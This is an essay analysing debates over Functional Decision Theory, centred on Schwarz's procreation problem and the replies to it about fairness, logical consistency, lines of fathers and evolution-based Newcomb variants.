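Defenders of FDT don't generally deny that its advice sounds wrong, but they don't think this counts for much. Heighn calls omnizoid's reaction to the leg case "understandable, but ultimately false". Another LessWrong user, dxu, thought Schwarz's remarks on Blackmail rested on a naive intuition, though its mistake wasn't immediately obvious. Schwarz answered that dxu had admitted the intuition was plausible, and that he could find no argument against it in either the paper or dxu's comment.

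Omnizoid gives the intuition more weight because experts share it. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* he says that no academic decision theorists accept FDT. An earlier version had counted Ben Levinstein, who has written about FDT with Soares. The lack of support is some evidence against the theory, but weaker evidence about this case, because philosophers have other reasons to stay away from FDT. Schwarz blamed the paper's presentation and, later, the hubris of FDT's defenders.

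A commenter called James proposed in 2022 to do without intuitions and treat each thought experiment like a test of a computer program. We would write the problem as code that takes a strategy and returns a score, then see which decision theory picks the highest-scoring strategy. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as success.

The procreation case shows how much it matters where you feed the strategy in. If you feed it in only where the chooser decides, refraining scores higher. If you also feed it in for the father, procreating scores higher, because a father who refrains leaves no one to have the better life. Writing the problem as code doesn't determine which of these to do. James assumed that FDT passes every such test, and Schwarz thought it failed all the ones in his post.

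*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions. It proposes reading FDT as a theory of what you should have committed yourself to in advance, and leaving the word "rational" to the academics. This reading helps explain why someone would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It helps less with the procreation problem, because the chooser could never have made a commitment that the father would have noticed. To get FDT's verdict, you would have to suppose that the father's commitments change along with the chooser's.

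Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay the blackmailer's $1, Yudkowsky and Soares think you would be irrational to pay, and Schwarz accepts that "neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises". He wrote that about Blackmail, where the two sides agree on very little. They agree on more in the procreation case, because Heighn also thinks a good decision theory is one that a designer would want to build into an agent. For a chooser whose father has already followed FDT, that standard favours not procreating, so Heighn mainly replies that it was unfair to give the chooser that father.

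## The reply that the comparison is unfair, and versions with a different father

Heighn accepts that the FDT chooser has the worse life in Schwarz's story. But in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* he argues that Schwarz's setup gives FDT and CDT choosers different problems, so comparing their lives shows nothing about which theory is better.

Suppose two women have fathers who followed FDT. The first woman also follows FDT, so supposing that she refrains means supposing that her father did too. She is choosing between a miserable life and, most likely, no life at all. The second woman follows CDT. Her father used a different function, so supposing that hers outputs "refrain" changes nothing about him, and she is choosing between a miserable life and a happy one. The first woman does as well as she can, and Heighn doesn't think her theory is at fault for the happy life never being open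 to her. He compares Schwarz's argument to criticising CDT because its followers earn less in Parfit's hitchhiker than EDT's followers earn in Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of CDT make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers can ask two-boxers the "why ain'cha rich?" question: if you choose so wisely, why do you have so little money? Two-boxers can answer that they had less to choose from. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the argument as a dialogue in which Chloe, a two-boxer, objects that Erica, a one-boxer, is comparing people who had different opportunities.

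Schwarz makes the point with the example of a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT order from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz says that who ends up richer matters only if everyone faces the same choice.

So Heighn relies on a principle that Schwarz accepts, but they disagree about whether the two women face the same choice. Schwarz can say they do, since both are alive and either would have a happy childless life if she refrained. Heighn says they don't, because he describes each woman's options by what would follow if her decision function had a different output.

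### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best everywhere. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to FDT agents. In the discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, one writer imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and another replies that, for any theory, you could invent a world that punishes its followers. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, says that for almost any pair of theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT's success in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate it, because that success doesn't generalise. Anyone who claims that FDT does better therefore has to say which problems should count.

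Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories on what they call *fair problems*, which they define informally as problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair. The predictor would be treating Carl unfairly if she scanned his brain and left the box empty because he followed CDT. But she only predicts whether he will take one box and doesn't care why. They argue that agents can choose what they do, even if they can't choose which decision procedure they run.

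The definition also excludes problems like Newcomb's Revenge, which pay people for what they would do in some other problem.

### Does Procreation fit the definition?

An FDT chooser who wrongly believes that the father followed FDT gains nothing by having children, but a defender of FDT can blame the false belief. The problem is fair only if the chooser's beliefs are accurate, so the father must have followed FDT.

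To check the other condition, you can keep an agent's act the same and change her theory. If the outcome changes, the problem rewards or punishes people for their theory. The problem with the mind reader who pays followers of EDT fails this check, since an FDT agent who behaved the same way would get nothing. Newcomb's problem passes, because a CDT agent who predictably took one box would find it full.

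Procreation passes this check too. If the FDT chooser disregards her theory and has no children, she gets the same happy life as the CDT chooser, because her father has already had her. If the CDT chooser has children, she is just as miserable as the FDT chooser. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn writes that the problem punishes people for following FDT, not for the decisions it recommends. By that standard he is wrong, because what each woman gets depends on what she does. The commenter D similarly defended the story of Fred and Alice: Alice's behaviour doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows, so "by any normal definition it is fair".

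Schwarz uses Procreation to make a different point from the punishment case that comes just before it. In that case, he imagines someone who sets out to punish FDT agents by giving them only bad options, and he remarks that an engineer in that environment would be wise not to build an FDT agent. An early commenter replied that no decision theory can solve this kind of problem, so it hardly counts against FDT.

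Heighn has a better precedent in a footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares. They imagine someone who owns a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl might win. The game passes the check above, since a Fiona who somehow acted differently from her copy would escape punishment. But Yudkowsky and Soares still find it intuitively unfair to her. They say we should compare her result with Carl's in a game where people have to act differently from a copy of Carl.

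A father who follows FDT is much like the copy of Fiona. This suggests a stricter condition than the one I gave above: a fair problem may not contain anything that runs one particular theory regardless of who the agent is. The condition allows a predictor who studies the agent, or the agent's psychological twin, because both change if the agent does.

 The father in Schwarz's story is not, because he follows FDT whatever his child follows.

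This condition makes Heighn's complaint precise, but it excludes many problems. Real people have to deal with others who reason in particular ways. Someone whose father really did follow FDT would be in Schwarz's problem, fair or not, and would still need advice. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, and that they don't know whether a match always exists.

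Even if Heighn is right about fairness, he has answered only Schwarz's claim that FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. People also use the case to argue that FDT gives absurd advice. That argument compares two acts open to the same agent and doesn't involve anyone who follows another theory.

### Giving the chooser a CDT father

Heighn also argues that a small change to the case makes CDT do worse than FDT. In a variant he calls ProcreationCDT, the father faced the same choice and followed CDT. According to Heighn, FDT and CDT choosers then both refrain from procreating, but the FDT choosers live happily and the CDT choosers don't exist. If he is right, we can't learn much about FDT from the original case.

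The table shows all four combinations of father and chooser. It uses Heighn's figures, in which a father who decides to procreate has a 99 per cent chance of having this child, and one who decides to refrain has a 1 per cent chance of having the child by accident.

| | FDT chooser | CDT chooser |
|---|---|---|
| **FDT father** (procreates) | Has children. 99% chance of existing. Miserable life (100,000) | Refrains. 99% chance of existing. Happy life (1,000,000) |
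| **CDT father** (refrains) | Refrains. 1% chance of existing. Happy life (1,000,000) | Refrains. 1% chance of existing. Happy life (1,000,000) |

The bottom row is a tie. A CDT father expects to be miserable with children, so he refrains whichever theory his child would have followed. Both kinds of child are very unlikely to be born, and the few who are all refrain, because an FDT chooser who knows that her father followed CDT has no reason to have children.

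Heighn makes FDT win by treating the two choosers differently. He takes it for granted that the FDT chooser exists, as the story says, but calculates how likely the CDT chooser is to exist. Both would live happily if he took both for granted, and both would almost certainly not exist if he calculated the chance for each.

He could reply that the CDT chooser shares a theory with her father and the FDT chooser doesn't. That is true, but it doesn't affect either chooser's chance of being born. We can conclude that the father refrained without supposing anything about his child's theory.

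Omnizoid didn't raise this objection. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* he granted that you can easily rig a scenario against any theory, and said it didn't matter because decision theories aren't theories of what is good for you. He could have pointed out that Heighn's scenario isn't rigged against CDT.

### Procreation*

Heighn's other variant is more successful. In Procreation*, the father followed whatever decision theory the chooser follows. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this kind of adjustment for the game with Fiona's copy.

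Whether followers of CDT can accept the chooser's reasoning depends on how the story is worded. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, the chooser says that if they didn't procreate, there is a significant probability that they wouldn't exist. Followers of CDT would reject this, since they are already alive and refraining wouldn't change that. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the chooser says instead that they might not exist if their *decision theory* recommended refraining, which followers of CDT can accept. Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares often conflate these two kinds of statement.

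Of 1,000 possible choosers who follow FDT, 990 are born and live miserably, for a total utility of 99 million. Of 1,000 who follow CDT, ten are born by accident and live happily, for a total of 10 million. Heighn concludes from these totals that FDT beats CDT.

His conclusion requires counting the people who were never born. Among the living, the ten CDT choosers are ten times as well off as the 990 FDT choosers. If fathers and children always made the same decision, no CDT choosers would be alive to compare.

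The next table puts the three versions together. Where the unborn count, they count as zero.

| Father's theory | Who counts | Average for FDT choosers | Average for CDT choosers | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | the living | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | CDT |
| FDT | the unborn too | 99,000 | 990,000 | CDT |
| CDT | the living | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | tie |
| CDT | the unborn too | 10,000 | 10,000 | tie |
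| same as the chooser's | the living | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | CDT |
| same as the chooser's | the unborn too | 99,000 | 10,000 | FDT |

FDT does better in only one of the six rows, the one where the father's theory varies with the chooser's and the unborn are counted.

Heighn defends the first of these steps by saying that a problem for comparing two theories should give both the same payoffs and probabilities. Each side can claim to meet this requirement. In Procreation*, anyone whose theory recommends procreating has a 99 per cent chance of existing, and anyone whose theory recommends refraining has a 1 per cent chance, so the same rule applies to everybody. But the FDT chooser there had a 99 per cent chance of being born and the CDT chooser only a 1 per cent chance, whereas in Schwarz's original both had a 99 per cent chance. By Wells's distinction, the two choosers in the original have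 the same opportunities and differ only in their decisions, while the choosers in Procreation* have very different opportunities.

Which version is more useful depends on what you want to know. Someone wondering which theory to follow already has a father, and changing their theory won't change his. A designer choosing a theory for a single agent is in the same position, but a designer choosing for a whole family faces Procreation*.

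### The exchange between omnizoid and Heighn

Omnizoid and Heighn argued about fairness over several posts in 2023. Heighn had written that followers of FDT with an FDT father "can't possibly do better than procreating". Omnizoid answered that they could do better by following CDT and enjoying a childless life. Heighn replied that following CDT wasn't an option, because the question was whether to procreate.

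Heighn is right that the story offers a choice between acts, but he doesn't always object to asking which theory to follow. When discussing Blackmail in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, he suggests asking which decision theory you would want to run, given that you might meet the problem. For Procreation, the answer is a theory that recommends refraining, for the same reason that a designer would build a chooser who refrains.

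In his next post, omnizoid wrote that people who follow his advice "objectively do better", since Heighn's agents are miserable and his aren't. But he also argues at length that being rational can leave you worse off, for example if a demon tortures only very rational people, or if roving bands beat up everyone who follows FDT. If so, he can't use his agents' happiness to show that they are rational.

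Readers discussed fairness under the same post. One cited an older paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, which argues that Newcomb's problem depends only on which boxes the agent chooses and not on her internal theory. Omnizoid answered that his examples just show that you sometimes lose by being rational. Another reader asked how a demon who pays followers of CDT would identify them. If the demon judged by their behaviour in something like Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who knew this would take two boxes and collect the money. Omnizoid stipulated that the demon is omniscient and that FDT agents can't change their theory. These stipulations make the demon's offer unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

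A third reader suggested replacing Procreation with the choice that Parfit's hitchhiker faces after reaching the city, because Heighn couldn't call that case unfair. Omnizoid thought the cases differed, since the hitchhiker has an earlier chance to act rationally and the child has none. The switch would also weaken Omnizoid's argument, because many people think that the hitchhiker should pay.

Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, said that omnizoid had only repeated himself about Procreation, and declined to discuss it further.

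### Is Newcomb's problem fair to CDT?

Schwarz had questioned the idea of a fair problem in his referee report, before Heighn used it against him. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, and followers of EDT will say this is the right standard. Followers of CDT will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what the agent gets depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he calls it peculiar and "tailored to FDT".

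Heighn asked Schwarz what he would say if somebody decided to punish agents for using CDT. Schwarz replied that this can happen, and does happen in Newcomb's problem. Heighn disagreed, arguing that the predictor punishes people for taking two boxes, which CDT agents choose to do, whereas FDT agents who get only bad options never had the chance to choose the good ones.

This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help Heighn with Procreation. The FDT agent chooses to have children and is miserable because of it. Heighn can avoid this objection by saying that the agent never had the option of a happy childless life. But then a follower of CDT can say that two-boxers never had the option of a full box, since the predictor had usually left it empty before they chose. Schwarz similarly compares Newcomb's problem with Newcomb's Revenge and finds the two demons "completely analogous",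 because each favours people with a certain disposition.

A defender of FDT can answer that the two-boxer did have the option in the sense that matters, because the predictor would have filled the box for someone disposed to take only that one. This is true even if we count only causal effects, as long as the disposition was in place before the prediction. The FDT chooser's disposition had no such effect on her father. To say that a happy life was unavailable to her, Heighn has to appeal to subjunctive dependence, which people who reject FDT don't think is relevant to what she should do.

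### Measuring performance

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He thinks settling on a measure is probably as hard as settling on a theory, and that it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories.

In Procreation, for example, if you hold the father fixed, the chance of being born is the same whatever the chooser does, so those who refrain score highest, as CDT recommends. If you instead let the father's theory vary with the chooser's and count the unborn as zero, the score for each act is the chance of existing if the chooser's theory recommends it, multiplied by the value of the life that follows. An FDT chooser maximises exactly this quantity, so FDT can't lose.

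FDT can't lose by Heighn's measure, even if the numbers change. If one in ten fathers who meant to refrain had this child by accident, refraining would score 100,000 and procreating 99,000. FDT would then recommend refraining, and the two theories would tie. The victory Heighn claims for FDT in Procreation* therefore follows from how he measures performance, and someone who doubts FDT has no reason to accept that measure.

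Heighn rejected Oesterheld's argument when a commenter put it to him. He said that the utilities in a problem are a clear measure of performance, and that an experiment could show that EDT is wrong. His example was XOR Blackmail, in which a predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on getting the letter. Paying does nothing about termites, but EDT recommends it because people who get the letter and pay turn out not to have termites. Heighn proposed having 1,000 people play, 500 with termites and 500 without, to see which theory performs best.

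Across all 1,000 players, those disposed to pay do worse, because some of them pay and gain nothing. Among the players who get a letter, those who pay do better, because none of them has termites. The utilities are the same either way, and the experiment doesn't determine which group to count.

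## The reply that the story contradicts itself

Heighn accepts the procreation story and objects to the comparison Schwarz draws from it. Two commenters under the post object to the story itself. They argue that nobody who follows FDT could have a father like the chooser's, so it hardly matters what FDT would recommend to someone with such a father.

In January 2019, one of them, whom Schwarz addresses as artifax, started with a deterministic version in which the father has children if and only if the chooser does. If the chooser refrains, then the father refrained too, and the chooser was never born. But the chooser is alive, which is a contradiction, so the chooser can conclude that they will procreate.

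Artifax thinks the problem is more serious, because even if you know you won't refrain, you can still ask whether you should. If you refrain, you don't exist, and a miserable life is better than not existing, so you should procreate. But you do exist, so "if I refrain, I exist" is also true, and a happy life is better than a miserable one, so you should refrain. Artifax infers from these contradictory conclusions that the chooser's world is inconsistent.

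The contradiction doesn't follow. The simplest kind of "if" sentence in logic, the material conditional, is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. For a chooser who procreates, "I refrain" is false, so "if I refrain, I exist" and "if I refrain, I don't exist" are both true, and they don't contradict each other. A world where the father procreated and the chooser does too fits everything in the deterministic version. Artifax has instead shown that material conditionals are useless for making decisions, because any that begin with an act you don't perform are true.

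Schwarz raises much the same worry about FDT in his referee report. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it, and accept whatever follows. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. If FDT's counterpossible suppositions worked like this, then supposing that FDT recommended an act it doesn't recommend would imply everything, including that the chooser both exists and doesn't exist. So this is a general problem for FDT, and the blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* discusses it for Newcomb's problem, which doesn't involve a father.

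Soares thinks that contradictions of this sort are harmless. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he answers an anonymous correspondent's questions about FDT. He argues that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will perform only one act, so a full enough description would show that all its other options are contradictory. The agent still has to consider those options in order to choose. Soares concludes that having to reason about something impossible doesn't show whether a situation is unfair to an agent. Artifax quotes his remark that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions", but if Soares is right, a contradiction in the refraining option is not unusual.

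### Why did the father procreate?

Artifax's other argument is harder to answer. If having children made the father miserable, he presumably had them because his own father also followed FDT and he wanted to have been born. The same explanation is then needed for the grandfather and the great-grandfather. Eventually we reach an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on what FDT recommends. He had no reason to make himself miserable, so he would have had no children, and the later generations would not exist. Artifax concludes that "No FDT agent can ever face this problem".

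In October 2022 the commenter James reached a similar conclusion in one step. The chooser has a reason to procreate, because refraining would probably mean never having been born. The father had no such reason, since "his own existence does not depend on the choice the way yours does". A father who followed FDT would therefore have refrained. James infers that the father's decision must have differed from the chooser's, and thinks any such difference would break the link between them.

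The two arguments work well together. The chooser in Schwarz's story has reason to believe that the father faced the "exact same choice", but Schwarz doesn't mention the grandfather. If the father's birth didn't depend on what FDT recommends, the choices weren't the same, and James has a point. If it did, we have to ask about the grandfather, and artifax's regress begins. A line of fathers with no beginning would escape both arguments, because everyone in it would have the same reason to procreate, but people haven't always existed.

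### What uncertainty can and can't do

Schwarz answered artifax two days later. He wrote that he had meant all the cases to be non-deterministic, so it was not impossible for CDT agents to do better in them. He answered James the same day, pointing out that the chooser only has reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. He added that CDT and EDT can handle the case without paradox.

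An imperfect link between father and child removes the contradiction in the deterministic version. If a father and child who both follow FDT occasionally act differently, a chooser who refrains is unusual but possible. Defenders of FDT can hardly object, because they do the same with their own examples. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect predictor weakens the interdependence between prediction and act without eliminating it. When the correspondent in the MIRI exchange suspected that XOR Blackmail contradicts itself if the predictor is perfect, Soares replied that the problem works just as well at 99 per cent accuracy. He thought it could probably work at 51 per cent, if termites cost enough compared with paying.

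Allowing for an imperfect link between deciding and procreating doesn't get rid of the regress. An ancestor who knows that his existence didn't depend on FDT still has no reason to procreate, so he would have a child only by accident. If that happens to one in a hundred of those who mean to refrain, as in Heighn's figures, four generations would require three accidents in a row, a one-in-a-million chance. Besides, Schwarz's chooser knows that his father decided to procreate, so his own birth wasn't an accident.

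The chooser's uncertainty about the father is more useful, because a reasonable belief can be false. Suppose the father simply wanted children, but the chooser has good evidence that he dreaded them and followed FDT. Nobody in this story has done anything that FDT forbids, and if the chooser is confident enough, FDT recommends procreating. The story is therefore possible, but it makes a weak objection because a defender can blame the chooser's misery on the false belief. The chooser might also become less confident after reading James's comment. A father who dreaded children, followed FDT and knew that his own birth didn't depend on FDT would have refrained, so the chooser can't have had such a father, barring accidents.

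The objection works only if the chooser is right about the father, and adding one more generation to the story makes this possible. Suppose the grandfather wanted children and had them. The father had good but misleading evidence that the grandfather dreaded children and followed FDT, so FDT recommended that the father procreate, and he did. The chooser has the same kind of evidence about the father, but this evidence is accurate. The father had exactly the same reason to procreate as the chooser has. James is right that the father's existence didn't depend on FDT's recommendation, but the father didn't know that, and FDT bases its recommendations on what an agent believes.

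### A line of fathers

Nobody in the family needs to have been misled. The following model is only an illustration, and no one in this debate has proposed it.

Imagine a line of men who all follow FDT. Each is certain to have a son if he decides to procreate and certain not to if he decides against it. As before, a childless life is worth 1,000,000 to them, a life with children 100,000, and never existing zero. The first man's father had never heard of decision theory and wanted a son, so the first man exists whatever FDT recommends. Each of the others exists only if the man before him procreated.

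Suppose first that everyone knows his place in the line. The first man's decision function gets the input "I am first", and its output for that input doesn't affect whether he was born. He compares 1,000,000 with 100,000 and refrains, so the line ends with him. If a second man somehow existed, he would refrain too, because his father's function had a different input, and changing the output for "I am second" needn't change the output for "I am first".

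I say "needn't" 

because Schwarz asks in his report whether FDT lets you suppose a different output for one problem while holding its output for another fixed. If it doesn't, he points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The answer depends on the agent's diagram of what depends on what, which the theory doesn't supply.

Now suppose that nobody can tell where he is in the line. Everyone's function gets the same input and gives the same output, so either all of them procreate or the first man refrains and nobody else is born. Let *c* be a man's credence that he is first. Then:

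EU(procreate) = 100,000

EU(refrain) = *c* × 1,000,000

If they all procreate, he exists and is miserable wherever he is in the line. If they all refrain, he has a happy life if he is first and no life otherwise. FDT therefore recommends procreating only when *c*, his credence that he is first, is below 0.1. If every birth is certain, the earlier formula for *q* gives the matching threshold of 0.9. A man who has no idea which of the *n* places is his should set *c* at 1/*n*.

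| Places in the line | Credence *c* in being first | Value of procreating | Value of refraining | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | refrain |
| 5 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | refrain |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | either |
| 20 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 50,000 | procreate |

In a line of twenty men, everyone procreates, including the first. He gives up 900,000 for nothing, since he would have been born anyway. But his reasoning isn't mistaken. He thought he was probably not first, and nineteen of the twenty men who think this are right. So a chooser's father can have faced the same choice, followed FDT and decided to procreate, without the story needing any accidents, false evidence or fondness for children.

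The line continues because nobody in it knows whether he is first. How long it must be for FDT to recommend procreating depends on how bad the misery is. If life with children is worth 500,000, three places are enough, but if it is worth only 10,000, more than a hundred are needed. Making the link between generations imperfect makes little difference. If a man who decides to procreate has a son with probability 0.99, and a man who decides to refrain has one by accident with probability 0.01, then with the original values FDT recommends procreating once the line has ten places, instead of the eleven needed when the link is perfect.

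As with *q*, the credence must be the one from before the man takes his own existence into account, or the recommendation becomes circular.

Real families don't fit Schwarz's case, because people usually know a fair amount about their parents and FDT has only had its name since 2017. Someone who follows it today can be almost certain that their father didn't, unless he reasoned that way before anyone had written the theory down. As the first in their family to follow FDT, they should not procreate. Schwarz's case requires a world where people have followed FDT for many generations and have kept poor family records. This is far-fetched, but so is the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

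### Does FDT avoid the problem?

So the story is logically impossible only if we add details that Schwarz doesn't give, such as that everyone knows his place in the line and always does what FDT recommends. Defenders of FDT often claim only that its followers hardly ever end up in the cases where it seems to lose. In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn says that a two-boxer who sees a full box is impossible if the predictor is perfect and very unlikely if the predictor is good.

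The most extreme example is MacAskill's Bomb. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated you, predicted that you would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box, since people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb there. Heighn argues in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that this counts in FDT's favour, because for every follower who dies, almost a trillion trillion save $100. Omnizoid replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the rarity of the case doesn't matter when you can see the bomb.

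Whoever is right about Bomb, Heighn's defence doesn't carry over to Procreation. A disposition to take the left box keeps the bomb out of it, but a disposition to procreate doesn't keep anyone out of the procreation problem, so misery is the normal result for FDT's followers. On Heighn's figures, a chooser who follows FDT and has an FDT father exists 99 times out of 100 and is miserable whenever he exists, and in the line of twenty all twenty men are miserable.

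Soares defends a more ambitious version of this reply, on which it counts in a theory's favour if a bad situation becomes inconsistent once a follower of that theory is put into it. His example is an agent who can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of hitting her brain, which would make her do the opposite of what she normally would and require a $1,000 hospital visit. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her. An EDT agent believes this and takes the $1, which makes it true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 anyway, so what she was told was false. In the LessWrong discussion of Omnizoid's post, a reader recommends Soares's piece as the best answer to Bomb.

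The deterministic version of Procreation has two consistent histories. Either father and child both procreate and the child is miserable, or the father refrains and there is no child. By recommending procreation, FDT rules out the history without a child and leaves the miserable one. This could count as a success, since the chooser prefers misery to never existing, and a commenter on Heighn's post claimed that a trivial calculation shows that winning agents "procreate in the miserable existence case". Artifax similarly argued that if the link is only probable, FDT still comes out ahead because it makes you more likely to exist. But both defences of FDT's advice assume that someone could be in a position to take it.

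The commenters are right that Schwarz leaves too much out. He doesn't say what the father believed about the grandfather, how confident the chooser is, or whether the chooser knows anything that the father didn't. As the table shows, such details can reverse FDT's recommendation, so Schwarz concludes too quickly that FDT recommends procreating. Writing the story as code, as James proposed, would expose these gaps, though James filled one of them by assuming that the father's birth didn't depend on FDT.

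This reply no longer protects FDT once we supply the missing details. In the line of twenty, FDT advises a man to have children even though he knows that he is alive and that a childless life would be ten times as good for him. Schwarz can object to that advice as he did to the original. To avoid this result, a defender would have to deny that following the same theory on the same evidence is enough to tie a son's choice to his father's.

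## What has to connect a choice to the chooser's existence

Everybody exists because of things that other people did, and most of those things have nothing to do with how the person now makes decisions. FDT advises the chooser to have children only if the father would have decided the other way had the chooser's decision function given the other output. Defenders and critics disagree about whether he would have, and some critics doubt that the question has an answer. Bloggers were arguing about similar cases seven years before Schwarz published his.

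### A god who reads blueprints

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes two boxes with $100 in each. You can take both boxes or only box B. Omega, a trustworthy being, tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had blueprints for many possible human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow into people who took only box B in this situation. He was very good at guessing.

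HonoreDB gives no figures, so suppose that Prometheus is right 99 per cent of the time and that your life is worth 1,000,000 to you, not counting the money. Under FDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,100 = 990,099, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,200 = 10,002. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and leaving $100 behind. A designer who wanted you to exist would also make you a one-boxer, because Prometheus looks at your blueprint.

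If never existing counts as zero, FDT recommends a sacrifice when it takes away a smaller share of your life's value than the share of your chance of existing that you would lose by refusing. Refusing Prometheus loses about 99 per cent of your chance of existing, and $100 is a tiny part of your life's value, so FDT recommends the sacrifice. In the procreation problem, on Heighn's figures, having children removes 90 per cent of your life's value. FDT therefore recommends having children only if refusing would lose more than 90 per cent of your chance of existing, which requires a very strong link between your choice and your father's.

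HonoreDB doesn't explain how Prometheus judged the blueprints, but FDT's recommendation depends on it. If he worked out how the grown person would reason about the boxes, he had a model of your decision function, and both your choice and his guess depend on that function. But he might instead have looked for a gene that is common among people who take one box. If your decision function had a different output, you would still have the same gene and the same chance of existing, so FDT recommends taking both boxes.

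MacAskill lists several Newcomb predictors of this second sort. One knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another goes by how you have acted before, and a third has painted a box green because green is your favourite colour. None of them runs anything like your algorithm, so MacAskill objects that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though one-boxing was supposed to be the reason for having the theory. Heighn agrees that FDT recommends this but doesn't see it as an objection, because he thinks you should take both boxes if the predictor only goes by nationality.

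### Evolution and the smoking lesion

In the second part of the post, HonoreDB replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which he calls Azathoth after H. P. Lovecraft's mindless god. People say that a knife has a handle because the handle will be useful, and one-boxers say that box B is full because they are going to leave box A behind. HonoreDB argues that, in the same sense, you exist because you are going to have lots of children. If so, a theory that recommends one-boxing also recommends having as many descendants as you can, even by cheating or worse, though you may weigh this against your other values. HonoreDB found the conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

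Several did so by pointing out that evolution doesn't predict anything. It produces descendants of creatures that reproduced, and it contains no model of you and no computation like yours. HonoreDB had expected a milder complaint, that you can't trade with something that has no mind, and answered that a law of physics could fill the boxes just as well as a predictor. That answers the milder complaint well, because FDT doesn't require whatever fills the boxes to have a mind. But FDT does require the contents to vary with your function's output, and what happened to your ancestors varied with what they did.

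One commenter compared Azathoth with the smoking lesion problem, which decision theorists have used against EDT since Brian Skyrms described it in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. You can't tell whether you have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

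CDT recommends smoking, since you gain $1,000 and smoking can't give you the lesion. EDT, in its standard form, treats your smoking as evidence that you have the lesion. It recommends abstaining if smoking raises your probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point, since an increase that large outweighs the $1,000. FDT agrees with CDT here. Whether an FDT agent gets cancer doesn't depend on her decision function, so she assigns cancer the same probability whether or not she smokes.

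In the commenter's comparison, smoking corresponds to defying your evolutionary drives, and abstaining to giving in and having many children. The lesion corresponds to genes that make people defy those drives and so made your birth less likely. Defying the drives would then be bad news about your genes but would not change them. A theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem, as FDT does, would therefore also defy the drives in the Azathoth problem.

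Another commenter replied that the lesion works through a single urge. Once you feel the urge to smoke, you have already received the bad news, and your decision doesn't change it. But whether genes get passed on depends on what people finally decide about having children, just as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend on your final decision. The first commenter answered that this is true of the genes you pass on but not of the genes you inherited.

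The reply then turned to genes. Suppose a gene affects how people decide whether to have children. If it makes them decide against having children, your ancestors who carried it had none, and you don't exist. Deciding settles what the algorithm outputs, so by deciding against children you would settle what the gene did to your ancestors. Someone objected that the ancestors who carried the gene did have children, since you exist.

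The reply conflates a gene with a decision function. A gene that makes people long for babies changes what they want, whereas FDT's function takes an agent's wants as given. Supposing that the function outputs "refrain" for someone with your wants doesn't change anyone's genes. One commenter made the related point that anyone who strictly follows a decision theory overrides their instincts, so their choice no longer shows much about their genes. The exception would be a gene for adopting the theory. The comparison with the lesion therefore holds for genes.

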